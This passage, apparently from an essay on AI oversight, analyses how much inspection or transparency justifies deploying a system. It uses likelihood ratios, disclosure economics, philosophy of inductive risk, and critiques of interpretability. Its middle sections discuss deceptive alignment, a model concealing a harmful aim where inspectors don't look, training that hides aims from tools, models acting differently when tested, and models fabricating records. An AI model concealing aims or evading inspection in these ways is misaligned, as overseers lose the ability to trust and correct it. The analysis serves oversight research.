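| 10,000 | 1,111 | 10.1 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 111,111 | 16.8 | 5 |

A bit is the amount of evidence that doubles the odds. The required ratio grows in proportion to the stakes, so it has no upper limit, but it is finite for every finite loss. The number of inspections grows much more slowly, from one to five as the stakes rise ten-thousandfold. The extra inspections also lead the overseers to turn away more sound systems, since only 59% of sound systems would pass all five.

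### Faults that every inspection misses

Treating inspections as independent is too optimistic, because real inspections seldom are. If five teams all question a model in English, none of them will find a fault that shows up only in Welsh, and neither will a sixth team that also uses English.

Suppose that 1% of unsound systems have a fault in a shared blind spot, so that every inspection treats them as it treats sound systems and passes 90% of them. The inspections work as before on the other 99%. The likelihood ratio of $n$ passes is now

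$$R_n = \frac{0.9^n}{0.99 \times 0.05^n + 0.01 \times 0.9^n}$$

One pass gives a ratio of 15.4, two give 76.6, three give 98.3 and four give 99.9. No number of passes brings it to 100. After many inspections, nearly all the unsound systems still passing are in the blind spot, and more inspections of the same kind can't distinguish them from sound systems.

In general, if a fraction $\beta$ of unsound systems is in the blind spot, the ratio stays below $1/\beta$. If a system has a 10% chance of being unsound before the inspections, a 1% blind spot therefore rules out deployment at stakes of 900 to 1 or more, however many inspections the system has passed. The blind spot has to be smaller than 0.09% of unsound systems at stakes of 10,000 to 1, and smaller than 0.0009% at a million to 1.

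The overseers can make progress by adding a different kind of inspection. If one of them speaks Welsh, and her test also passes 90% of sound systems and only 5% of those in the old blind spot, the ceiling on the ratio rises from 100 to 1,800. That is enough for stakes of up to about 16,000 to 1, although she has learned nothing about how the model does arithmetic or why it prefers some words to others. Another team could explain 99% of the model's mechanisms without raising the ceiling, if the Welsh fault lay in the remaining 1%. So very high stakes require smaller blind spots, not necessarily a more complete account of the system.

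Showing that a blind spot is small is much harder than specifying how small it should be. Nobody could confirm a figure of nine in a million by counting, because that would take hundreds of thousands of systems already known to be unsound. At the highest stakes, overseers would need another reason to think their inspections cover the faults that matter, and they should refuse the system if they have none.

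### What further information is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of a piece of information by how much better people can expect to do if they get it before they choose. If the firm has only its 10% prior, running the program has an expected result of $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 50$, a loss of £4.1 million, so the firm should refuse and gain nothing. If it first inspects the program and runs it only after a pass, its expected gain in millions of pounds is

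$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 0.05 \times 50 = 0.56$$

The inspection is therefore worth £560,000. An infallible one would be worth £900,000, because the firm would run every sound program and no faulty one. No information could improve on that, so for this decision complete transparency is worth at most £900,000, or £340,000 more than a single inspection.

Further information has no value when it cannot change the decision. After two independent passes, the odds are 2,916 to 1 that the program is sound. If it then failed a third inspection, the odds would fall to about 307 to 1, well above the 50 to 1 that the firm needs. The firm would run the program either way, so it has no reason to pay for the third inspection. (A report of a definite fault, rather than a bare "fail", could change the decision.) If the stakes were high enough to require odds of 10,000 to 1, two passes would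 not be enough, and the third inspection would determine whether the firm ran the program.

Even when an inspection is worth having, overseers may not need all of its results. Suppose that the inspector actually gives one of three grades:

| Grade | Sound systems | Unsound systems | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Doubtful | 30% | 4% | 7.5 |
| Bad | 10% | 95% | 0.1 |

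If she reports "pass" for both clean and doubtful systems, the inspection has the same 90% and 5% pass rates as before. At stakes of 50 to 1, the firm needs a ratio of about 5.6. Both grades exceed that, so the firm would run the program either way and loses nothing if she merges them. At 100 to 1 it needs a ratio of 11, and a doubtful grade is no longer enough. If the sound program is still worth £1 million, merging the grades now reduces the firm's expected gain from £440,000 to £310,000.

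The statistician David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. Let $\theta$ be the true state of the system (sound or unsound), $x$ the result of one inspection and $y$ the result of another. The first inspection is at least as good for everyone, whatever their stakes and prior, exactly when

$$P(y \mid \theta) = \sum_x M(y \mid x)\,P(x \mid \theta)$$

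for some rule $M$ that does not depend on $\theta$. In other words, somebody who saw only $x$ could produce a substitute for $y$ without looking at the system again, as the inspector does when she turns grades into passes. If neither inspection can stand in for the other in this way, each is better for some decision, so Blackwell's ranking is another partial order.

A shorter disclosure can also be as good as a longer one for every decision. If a developer runs the same test 1,000 times, and each run has the same independent chance of failure, overseers can learn as much about that chance from the number of failures as from the full list of results in order. The list also shows which runs failed, but that has no bearing on whether the system is sound.

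### Who should set the threshold

Philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether the seriousness of a mistake should affect how much evidence people require. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, held that it has to. Scientists accept hypotheses that no amount of evidence can completely verify, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

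He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that detonating the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had settled on that probability and not a higher one. He took for granted that, even with so much at stake, their standard would be short of certainty.

The logician Richard Jeffrey agreed that it matters how bad a mistake would be, but denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he considers a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The evidence may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, will mislead one of them. Jeffrey thought the scientist should give them both the probability and let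 them decide for themselves.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that announcing that a probability is 98% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 98%, which again requires judging how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he admitted that his view had serious difficulties. One is that textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws, without saying how well the evidence confirms them.

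Jeffrey's proposal is good advice about disclosure. An evaluator who certifies a model as "safe" has assumed how much harm a mistake would do, and that may differ between a hospital and a games company that both want to use the model. If she instead reports how often her tests pass sound and unsound systems, each organization can work out whether a pass is good enough for its own purpose.

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that evaluators can leave value judgements to others only up to a point. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, she uses Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She finds that scientists also take such risks well before the final verdict, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. The officials who receive the final figure usually don't see those choices, so they can't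 weigh the risks themselves.

Her examples come from studies of whether dioxin, a pollutant, causes cancer in laboratory animals. If researchers demand a bigger difference between exposed and unexposed animals before they blame the dioxin, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real harm. With a given test, they can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, they need a better test, such as one with more animals. The table of grades shows the same tradeoff. If overseers accept only clean systems, the share of unsound systems they accept falls from 5% to 1%, but the share of sound systems they accept also falls, from 90% to 60%.

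An evaluator makes a trade of this kind when she decides whether a model's ambiguous answer counts as a failure. A summary of her results may not show the trade, so she should disclose the rule she used for ambiguous answers.

Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, maintains that Douglas and others have not refuted Jeffrey or Isaac Levi. Levi objected that the argument confuses deciding what to do with deciding what to believe, and that only decisions about what to do presuppose value judgements. Deploying a system is a decision about what to do, so the stakes bear on deployment even if Levi is right about belief.

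### Whether stakes change what people know

Some philosophers go further than Rudner and claim that the stakes affect whether a person knows something. The main example in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (Fantl and McGrath 2002) is a pair of cases about a train from Boston. In one, you are taking a relaxing trip to Providence, and a stranger on the platform tells you that the train makes all the little stops, including Foxboro. The Foxboro stop hardly matters to you, and you seem to know that the train stops there. In the other, your career depends on getting to Foxboro, and you overhear the same remark. Now it seems that you don't know and should check.

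Your evidence is the same in both cases, so if these intuitions are right, whether you have enough evidence to know depends on more than the evidence itself. Fantl and McGrath consider the intuitions too weak to rest their case on, so they argue from the link between knowledge and rational action. If you know that the train stops in Foxboro, and know that boarding is your best option if it does, then you know that boarding is best, and it is rational to board. If it isn't rational to board without checking, you didn't know. The *Introduction* to Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) defends a similar thesis, that a person's practical interests partly determine what they know.

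Weatherson, who also thinks that knowledge depends on interests, believes that most philosophers who write about these cases hold a rival view, that the stakes change what you should do but not what you know. On this view, you can know that the train stops in Foxboro and still be foolish to rely on it when your career is at risk. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, argues that the standard for relying on a claim varies with the context and is sometimes higher than knowledge. She points out that two people can know the same thing while one of them is in a better position. A doctor and a patient may both know that the patient has arthritis, but the doctor has also seen the test results.

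Weatherson replies that this view leads people to say strange things. A cautious woman who has read that the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415, but refuses a dangerous bet on it, would have to explain her refusal by saying that the battle was in 1415 but might not have been. That does sound odd, but so does saying that somebody can, in effect, make you forget a date by offering you a bet on it.

An overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on either view you should check the train in the second case but don't have to be certain before you board. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) rejects absolute certainty as the standard. He argues that people couldn't even plan a dinner if they could start only from what they know with absolute certainty. They should be surer that a guest has no peanut allergy than that the guest likes fish, and how much surer depends on how much harm a mistake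 would do and how hard it would be to find out more.

The dispute raises the question of whose stakes count. Fantl and McGrath's *Critical Study* of Hawthorne and Stanley explains that the two philosophers look to the stakes of the person who has the belief, not those of whoever is describing it. On this view, a developer who would collect most of the gain and bear little of the loss might count as knowing that a model is sound on evidence that would leave other people affected by the model in doubt. A regulator setting the threshold should therefore include everyone's losses in $L$.

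### Unlimited losses, unknown priors and precaution

All the thresholds so far depend on $L$ being finite. If the loss were infinite, $B/L$ would be zero, and no inspection could justify deployment while any doubt remained. Weatherson describes a bet that seems to carry an infinite loss. If the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, an infant somewhere will get one second of pure joy, and if it did not, all of humanity will suffer for eternity. Nobody should take this bet because a history book gives that date, however reliable the book is. Someone might conclude that when everything is at stake, only full transparency could justify deployment.

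But even full transparency would leave some doubt. Overseers who had examined every mechanism in a model could still have misunderstood one or made a reasoning error. If the loss really is infinite, they should refuse the model no matter how transparent it is, so the argument supports a permanent ban and gives no special support to transparency.

Treating a catastrophe as an infinite loss doesn't clearly support a ban, because refusing a model can also be dangerous. There is some tiny chance that the refused model would have found the cure for a plague that ends humanity. If that loss is infinite too, both choices have an expected value of minus infinity, so expected value can't rank them. An enthusiast could equally claim an infinite benefit to justify any risk, as in Pascal's wager, which says that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a reason to believe in God.

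The intuition about the bet holds even if the loss is finite. A second of one infant's joy is so small beside even a year of suffering for all humanity that the bet would require far higher odds than evidence from any history book could justify. The required odds would also be enormous for human extinction if the loss is finite, as it is on most ways of counting lives. Such odds may be out of reach at present, in which case the overseers should refuse the model for now.

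A loss can also be irreversible without being infinite. Suppose overseers would lose a tenth of the benefit by waiting a year, but would learn for certain whether the system is sound. Compared with waiting, deploying now gains them only that tenth, so they should deploy now only if the odds that the system is unsound are below $0.1B/L$. At stakes of 100 to 1, this raises the required likelihood ratio from 11 to 111. Like the man with the phone, they should demand much more evidence when they would give up little by checking. If they could undo the damage from a bad deployment, $L$ would be smaller and they would have less reason to wait.

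A more practical objection is that nobody knows the prior. The figure of 10% was only a supposition, and a new kind of AI system may have no track record to base one on. At stakes of 10,000 to 1, someone who puts the chance that the system is unsound at 1% needs a ratio of 101, while someone who puts it at 50% needs 10,000. With independent inspections of the kind described above, the first person would require two passes and the second would require four. They could settle the disagreement by using the more pessimistic prior, and the requirement would still be finite.

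Other critics think that comparing average gains and losses is the wrong method when a catastrophe is possible, and would prefer a precautionary rule. One such rule forbids deployment if the chance of catastrophe is above one in a million, whatever the benefits. With a 10% prior, overseers who follow it need a ratio of

$$\frac{999{,}999}{9} = 111{,}111$$

which is what the other method requires at stakes of a million to 1. The rule is stricter than expected value when the benefits are large, but overseers can satisfy it with a partial disclosure.

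A much stricter rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst result of deploying is $L$ and the worst result of refusing is only a missed benefit, so the overseers would have to refuse unless they were certain that $L$ would not occur. But anyone who applied this rule consistently would never cross a road. Jeffrey discusses a related rule, the statistician Abraham Wald's "minimax" criterion, which is to choose the procedure whose expected loss is smallest under the least favourable hypothesis. It doesn't need a prior. Jeffrey calls it a counsel of extreme pessimism, because its followers act as though nature knew what they feared most and had arranged the world accordingly. He accepts that maximum caution is sometimes wise but says nobody has explained when. One plausible case is the inspection of a system that might be deliberately hiding its faults,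 since the inspector would then have a real opponent.

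## Whether any undisclosed part could hide the danger

A food inspector who opens one crate in ten at random will find about a tenth of the crates that went off in transit. If a smuggler packed the crates and knew which ones she would open, she would find none of his contraband. The best argument for full transparency treats a capable AI system as a possible smuggler:

1. A capable system may have a harmful aim and a reason to conceal it, since its overseers would retrain it or switch it off if they knew.
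2. The system, or the training that shaped it, can place that aim wherever inspectors do not look.
3. A clean partial disclosure is therefore no evidence that the system is sound.
4. So at high stakes, only full disclosure will do.

"Full disclosure" here has to mean full explanation, since access to the weights alone would not reveal the aim.

The worry about concealment has some basis. Researchers have deliberately trained models to have hidden aims, and OpenAI reports, in a post on how it measures whether models behave as intended, that its audits caught models fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Covering up one mistake is very different from having a lasting harmful aim, but when the stakes are a million to one, even a small chance of such an aim matters.

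*Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) lists "adversarial dynamics" and the opacity of AI cognition as separate obstacles to AI safety. The argument that any undisclosed part could hide the danger depends on both. If a system were opaque but had no tendency to conceal anything, its faults would not be placed to avoid inspection, and inspecting part of the system would find a proportionate share of them. Amodei wrote in 2025 that opacity by itself already keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings, because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. Concealment would make this worse, because the mistakes would be in exactly the places nobody had checked.

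### Best-case and worst-case transparency

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger made a version of this argument in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). He worried mainly about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it is playing along with the process. Such a model might misbehave only in situations its overseers find very hard to simulate, so behavioural tests might never expose it.

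Hubinger distinguished two kinds of transparency. Best-case transparency means understanding some chosen part of a model, such as what a particular attention head does. Worst-case transparency means being able to answer a question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain kind of mechanism anywhere. If $D(x)$ means that part $x$ is dangerous, researchers with best-case transparency can show for some part $a$ that $D(a)$ is false. Overseers want to know that

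$$D(x) \text{ is false for every part } x$$

Researchers could explain most of a model's important parts and still be unable to rule out deception. Hubinger thought it might well remain in the parts they could not read, or in the way the readable parts worked together.

Hubinger also saw a problem with using inspection to correct a model. Suppose an inspection tool indicates that a model cares about gold coins, and its developers train it until the tool no longer does so. The model may have stopped caring about gold coins, or it may still care about them in a form that the tool misses. Training rewards both outcomes equally, so it could hide an aim without any scheming by the model. Hubinger called a tool "robust to training" if it would stay accurate when a model was trained against it, and in 2022 he considered progress towards such tools essentially nonexistent. Developers can avoid some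 of the problem by keeping certain inspections out of training, so that training doesn't push the model towards passing them.

Even a tool that could search a whole model might work only on models that weren't trying to evade it. Hubinger concluded that such a tool would be hard to rely on unless overseers could rule out deception in some other way.

### Reading silence as bad news

Overseers might try to get full disclosure by assuming the worst about whatever a developer withholds. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that this can work very well.

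Suppose ten developers run the same safety test on their models and get scores of 1 through 10, one score each. Customers pay in proportion to the score they expect a model to have. Developers may withhold their scores but can't lie about them, because customers can check any published score.

If nobody published, customers would expect the average score of 5.5, so the developers with 6 or more would do better by publishing. Customers would then know that the silent developers had scores from 1 to 5 and would expect 3 from them, so the developers with 4 and 5 would publish too. The expected score would fall to 2, the developer with 3 would publish, and so on until only the developer with a score of 1 was silent and customers could infer its score. Economists call this unravelling.

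It depends on several conditions. Developers must know their results, and customers must know that they do. Customers must be able to verify what developers publish, agree on which results are good, and draw the right conclusion when a developer publishes nothing. The burden of publishing must also be small. If it were equivalent to losing one point, the three lowest scorers would stay silent.

In a 1985 study of corporate disclosure, Ronald Dye showed that silence is also weaker evidence of a bad result when a company may have nothing to report. Suppose ten other developers never ran the test, and customers can't tell them from the ten that did. A developer that scored 4 or less can now hide among the untested ones by staying silent, because customers expect a silent developer to score about 4.6.

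Most of these conditions could hold for an AI company's test results. Evaluators with access comparable to an employee's could verify which tests the company ran, and they would know how to interpret the results. A regulator could therefore reasonably treat a missing result as a failure. Publishing details of a model may help competitors or attackers, but the company could show sensitive results to the evaluators alone.

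The first condition fails for a hidden aim because the developer doesn't know whether the model has one. The developer's silence about the unexplained parts of the network is therefore like the silence of the developers who never ran the test. The model might have more information about itself than its developer does, but overseers can't verify its reports unless they already have a reliable way to inspect it.

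Unravelling also doesn't lead to full explanation, even when all the conditions hold, because a developer gains nothing by publishing a fact that wouldn't change anyone's estimate of the model. The result therefore supports disclosing every finding that bears on whether the model is sound. That is a strict requirement, but it still lets a developer leave out a great deal.

### Who chooses what inspectors see

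A clean partial disclosure is sometimes no evidence that a system is sound. If a developer or a system chooses what to show, and an unsound system can always find something clean to show, then sound and unsound systems are equally likely to produce a clean disclosure. The likelihood ratio is 1, so overseers should be as worried as before. Similarly, an employer learns little from glowing references because nearly every applicant can find two people who will write one.

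It is very different if the inspectors choose at random, after the system is fixed. Suppose a system processes payments and does something harmful in a fraction $q$ of cases. If inspectors check $n$ cases at random, the chance that they miss the harmful pattern every time is $(1-q)^n$. To have a 95% chance of catching it at least once, they need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

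About 3,000 checks give overseers a 95% chance of finding a pattern present in 0.1% of cases. The system can't hide the pattern from these checks, because nobody knew in advance which cases the overseers would examine. If sound systems always pass, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of at least 20 in favor of the system being sound. With a 10% prior chance that the system is unsound in this way, that is enough for stakes of up to 180 to 1. The ratio rises quickly with further checks, so about 11,600 clean checks provide the ratio of 111,111 needed at stakes of a million to 1.

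Rarer patterns take many more checks to find. If the harmful pattern appears in one case in a million, inspectors need about 3 million checks for the same 95% chance of finding one. A pattern that rare can still matter, because a system that handled 10 million payments a day would produce it about ten times a day.

Inspectors can make fewer checks if they know where a pattern would have to be to do serious harm. Suppose a pattern affects one in a million payments, all of them over £1 million, and payments that large make up a thousandth of the total. The pattern then affects one in a thousand of the large payments, so inspectors who care only about those can make 3,000 random checks of them instead of 3 million checks of all payments. To choose the right group, they have to know how the system could cause a disaster, but they don't need to know how it works inside.

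OpenAI acknowledges in its post that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, and that some serious failures may be too rare to show up in routine use. The company therefore gives AI agents considerable computing power to search for them. The agents change the task or its setting, watch how the model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They may find a rare failure far sooner than random checks would. But if they find nothing, the $3/q$ formula doesn't apply, and overseers have to use the agents' record of finding known failures to judge how far to trust that result.

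Random checks work only if inspectors recognise the pattern when they see it. If they recognise it half the time, they need twice as many checks, and if none of them can recognise it, no number of checks will help. The system must also behave the same way when someone is checking. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the evaluation itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models, but were less useful for estimating how often any one of them would misbehave.

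Overseers can avoid this problem by sampling records of real use, since they choose which records to read after the system has acted and it can't adjust its behavior to their choice. This works well for a payments system whose errors a bank can reverse, but the check may come too late for a system that could do irreversible harm the first time it misbehaves.

### How much of the mechanism to explain

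The same reasoning applies to a model's mechanisms. Suppose that inspectors explain a randomly chosen fraction $c$ of them and that a harmful aim, if there is one, depends on a single mechanism. They will miss it with probability $1-c$, so if they find nothing wrong, the likelihood ratio is

$$R = \frac{1}{1-c}$$

Explaining half the mechanisms gives a ratio of only 2, and explaining 99% gives 100. At stakes of 10,000 to 1, with the usual 10% prior, the overseers need a ratio of 1,111, so they would have to explain 99.91% of the mechanisms. On these assumptions the concealment argument is nearly right, because a developer would gain little from leaving the other 0.09% unexplained.

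An aim is easier to find if it depends on many mechanisms. If it depends on ten, and explaining any one of them would reveal the aim, inspectors who explain a random half of the model will miss all ten only about once in 1,024 times. A model that deceived its overseers over a long period would presumably have to track what they know, plan ahead and adjust its answers, and it is hard to see how one small mechanism could do all this.

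But if the ten mechanisms were dangerous only together, inspectors could explain each one separately and still miss the danger. Inspectors also begin with the easiest mechanisms rather than choosing at random, so if harmful aims tend to involve the messier parts of a network, explaining 90% of the mechanisms will give a ratio below 10. Nobody knows how a concealed aim would be spread through a large model, so overseers can't yet work out how much assurance a given percentage provides.

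### Searching everywhere for one thing

To show that no part of a model is dangerous, overseers have to search the whole model, but they don't have to understand all of it. An accountant can establish that a ledger of 50,000 payments contains none above £10,000 by sorting the column of amounts, without finding out who received the money or why.

Worst-case transparency requires a search like the accountant's. Hubinger mentioned that researchers could achieve it through full explanation, by explaining parts of the model until they understood all of it and then looking for the dangerous property. He expected it to be easier to train models to be transparent throughout, so that people could check them for particular properties.

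The accountant can search easily because she can define a large payment exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of a deceptive mechanism. Hubinger wanted tools that could find properties people can recognise but not define in advance. Inspectors who rely on recognition may have to understand each part of a model fairly well before they can rule it out. This makes searching a model more like explaining it, but searching still requires less, because inspectors don't have to explain a part fully once they can tell it isn't deceptive.

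Overseers could also look for something that deception requires and that is easier to detect. Hubinger called this precursor checking. His example is a model's planning horizon, or how far ahead it plans. If deceiving the training process requires planning beyond the end of training, a model that plans only a few steps ahead can't do it. Overseers could then rule out deception without finding every place it might be. But the precursor must be necessary for deception, and Hubinger pointed out that a model with a short horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so act much like one with a long horizon.

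A thorough search can miss the danger if it looks for the wrong property. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system honest if it believes what it says, and truthful if what it says is true. They point out that if training rewards a system for saying something false and also checks that it is honest, the system has an incentive to come to believe the falsehood. They call this "strategic delusion". Inspectors who searched every part of such a system for lies would find none, but its users would still hear the falsehood. To catch it, the inspectors would have to check the system's statements against the facts, which they can do without looking inside the system.

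### Gauthier's translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier considers when people who can't fully see each other's motives can safely trust each other to keep agreements that each would gain from breaking. A "straightforward maximiser" breaks an agreement whenever she would gain by it. A "constrained maximiser" keeps her agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she would gain by cheating them. If everyone were transparent, so that others could see which type they were, constrained maximisers would cooperate with one another and nobody could exploit them, but if everyone were opaque, they couldn't tell whom to trust. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their type better than by guessing but without certainty.

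He asked how good these judgements have to be. Suppose two people get 2/3 each if both cooperate and 1/3 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the cheat gets 1. Suppose also that half the population are constrained maximisers. Let $p$ be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and $q$ the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator and is exploited.

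A constrained maximiser can count on 1/3 as a baseline. Half the time she meets someone of her own type, and with probability $p$ she gains another 1/3. The other half of the time she meets a straightforward maximiser, and with probability $q$ she loses her 1/3. Her expected payoff is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{3} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{q}{3}$$

A straightforward maximiser starts from the same baseline. Half the time he meets a constrained maximiser, and with probability $q$ he exploits her and gains 2/3, so his expected payoff is

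$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2q}{3}$$

The constrained maximiser does better if $p > 3q$, that is, if the chance of mutual recognition is more than three times the chance of exploitation. If mutual cooperation yields only 1/2, she gains 1/6 from it instead of 1/3, and the condition becomes $p > 6q$. With $p$ at 0.8 and $q$ at 0.2, she does better in the first case but not in the second.

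Higher stakes make the condition stricter. If exploitation leaves the victim with −10 instead of 0, and mutual cooperation is again worth 2/3, $p$ must be more than 33 times $q$. Since $p$ can't exceed 1, the chance of exploitation has to be below about 3%, but it doesn't have to be zero. For an overseer, $p$ would be roughly the chance of accepting a sound system and $q$ the chance of accepting an unsound one. The ratio $p/q$ is then close to the likelihood ratio of a passed inspection, and Gauthier's condition roughly sets a minimum for it.

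Some critics question whether constrained maximisation is rational even among people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, most game theorists think that if people can choose how to make decisions, that choice is a move in a larger game, which standard theory can analyse. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to one person entering a population of simple rule-followers who aren't rational actors.

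The analogy with a trained AI system has further problems. Gauthier's agents adopt their own dispositions, whereas a model gets its dispositions from training. He also treats $p$ and $q$ as fixed. People find it hard to fake good character for years among neighbours who know them, so $q$, the chance of exploitation, may stay fairly stable in a village. But training directly shapes a model's friendly manner, and training that makes the model seem more trustworthy could raise $q$ without anyone noticing. Mistakes about people are also largely independent, so someone who misjudges one stranger may judge the next correctly, but an overseer who misjudges a model misjudges every copy of it.

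Gauthier's calculation shows that cooperation can be beneficial without full transparency, even when some of the other parties would cheat. But an overseer can't use it to find $p$ and $q$ for a particular model, or to determine whether those values will still hold for the next one.

### Interpretability as one layer among several

Many people have hoped that interpretability would make $q$ very small. They reasoned that a deceptive model's internal processes would be much harder to fake than its outputs. Neel Nanda once believed this, but in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) he calls the argument "an isolated demand for rigor", because its proponents rightly point out the flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally serious ones in interpretability.

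Nanda argues that inspection tools make errors and miss things even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. Researchers also have no independent way to check their explanations of what a network is doing. Above all, it is very hard to prove that something is absent. Nanda asks how much of a model people would have to understand to be sure they hadn't missed a deceptive mechanism, and whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. He thinks interpretability is more likely to show that a model is misaligned than that it isn't, and that overseers learn little from finding nothing.

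A clean partial disclosure is a little evidence of safety, rather than none. Suppose a method finds a harmful aim in 60% of the models that have one and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4, or 2.5, in favor of safety. Three independent methods of this quality would give about 16. Overseers would need eight to reach a ratio of 1,111, and it is doubtful that eight independent methods exist.

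Nanda similarly recommends a portfolio of defences. Interpretability can be useful in it even if it is no more accurate than other methods, provided it makes different mistakes. Probes that need little compute could monitor a model continuously and trigger slower, more compute-intensive checks when they detect something suspicious. Interpretability could also help researchers find out whether a model passed a behavioural test only because it recognised the test. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda described himself as a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective.

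The earlier *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) went further, claiming that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially countering deceptive alignment. That seems too strong if interpretability and its alternatives fail in different ways.

In the LessWrong discussion of Nanda's post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a system from that part and run it without the rest. This would answer the concealment argument by removing the unexplained 0.1%, along with any deceptive mechanism in it, instead of explaining it. Nanda replied that current explanations could include things nobody had understood, for example through the exact values of a model's activations, and that many individually sensible pieces might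 combine in unexpected ways. His main concern was whether anyone could do this at all. Another participant estimated that existing explanations accounted for something like 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models they covered. Cammarata's higher figures from 2026 measure something else, so they don't resolve this concern.

Leaving out the last 0.1% could also do harm. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that compressing a model into its core features loses the unusual cases that matter for performance and safety. For example, a simplified driving system that worked perfectly except when a child ran into the road in fog would be worse than the opaque one it replaced.

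A second reply defends inspecting a model's internals. Companies train their models' outputs heavily to sound friendly and helpful, whereas models in academic experiments have usually had much less of this training. Asking a model about its aims may therefore work much better in experiments than on a commercial product, whose internals may be a more reliable guide to its aims than its answers. Nanda agreed in principle that this training pressure is a problem for behavioural methods. The advantage of inspecting internals would shrink, though, if developers began to train against what their inspection tools found, as in the gold coins example.

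A third commenter thought that overseers don't need to list everything in a model. In his view, a fairly well-aligned model will tend either to conceal its remaining faults and pass them on to its successors, or to help people make its successors better. Overseers would then only need to know whether deception was high and rising or low and falling. That would be a much easier question, but he conceded that its ease depends on further assumptions, and that it could become hard if they were false. For instance, a model indifferent to its successors' aims would fit neither description.

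Researchers who work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their aims are harmful, usually assume that a model could defeat all of these methods, so they try to limit what it can do. If a model has no way to move money, a hidden aim of stealing is much less dangerous, and its overseers need less evidence about its aims. Such limits are harder to impose on a model that helps build its successor, because that work requires broad access.

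Nanda expects early powerful systems to be far easier to evaluate and control than superintelligent ones, which would be much more intelligent than any human. He doubts that either interpretability or behavioural tests will become highly reliable for superintelligence without major breakthroughs, and suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thinks people can decline to build superintelligence, rely on less powerful AI systems to discover better methods, or deploy superintelligence without fully reliable safeguards and hope for the best.

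## Whether proven reliability can replace understanding, and what complete disclosure costs

If overseers can't explain how a system works, they might trust it because it has worked before. Doctors do this with medicines. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone found out how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a good record is also enough for an opaque AI tool in a court or a hospital.

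### Interpretable models or accurate ones

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models that are interpretable by design for such decisions. The usual alternative is to build an opaque model and then a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that the second model can't match the first perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, so she thinks users can't trust either model.

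A model built to explain another model may make the same predictions for different reasons. Most models that predict reoffending use a defendant's age and criminal record but not race. Because age and record are correlated with race in the data, an explanatory model could get the same predictions from race, and a defendant who read its explanation would be misinformed about his score. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica probably mistook an explanation of this kind for how COMPAS works when it accused COMPAS of racial bias.

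Rudin's other main premise is that interpretable models needn't be less accurate. When data come in meaningful categories, such as age or number of arrests, simple methods usually predict about as well as complex ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, and her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

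COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, is equally accurate. It also gives clerks less to get wrong. If they mistype 1% of entries at random, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 entries is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

With two entries, it is about 2%.

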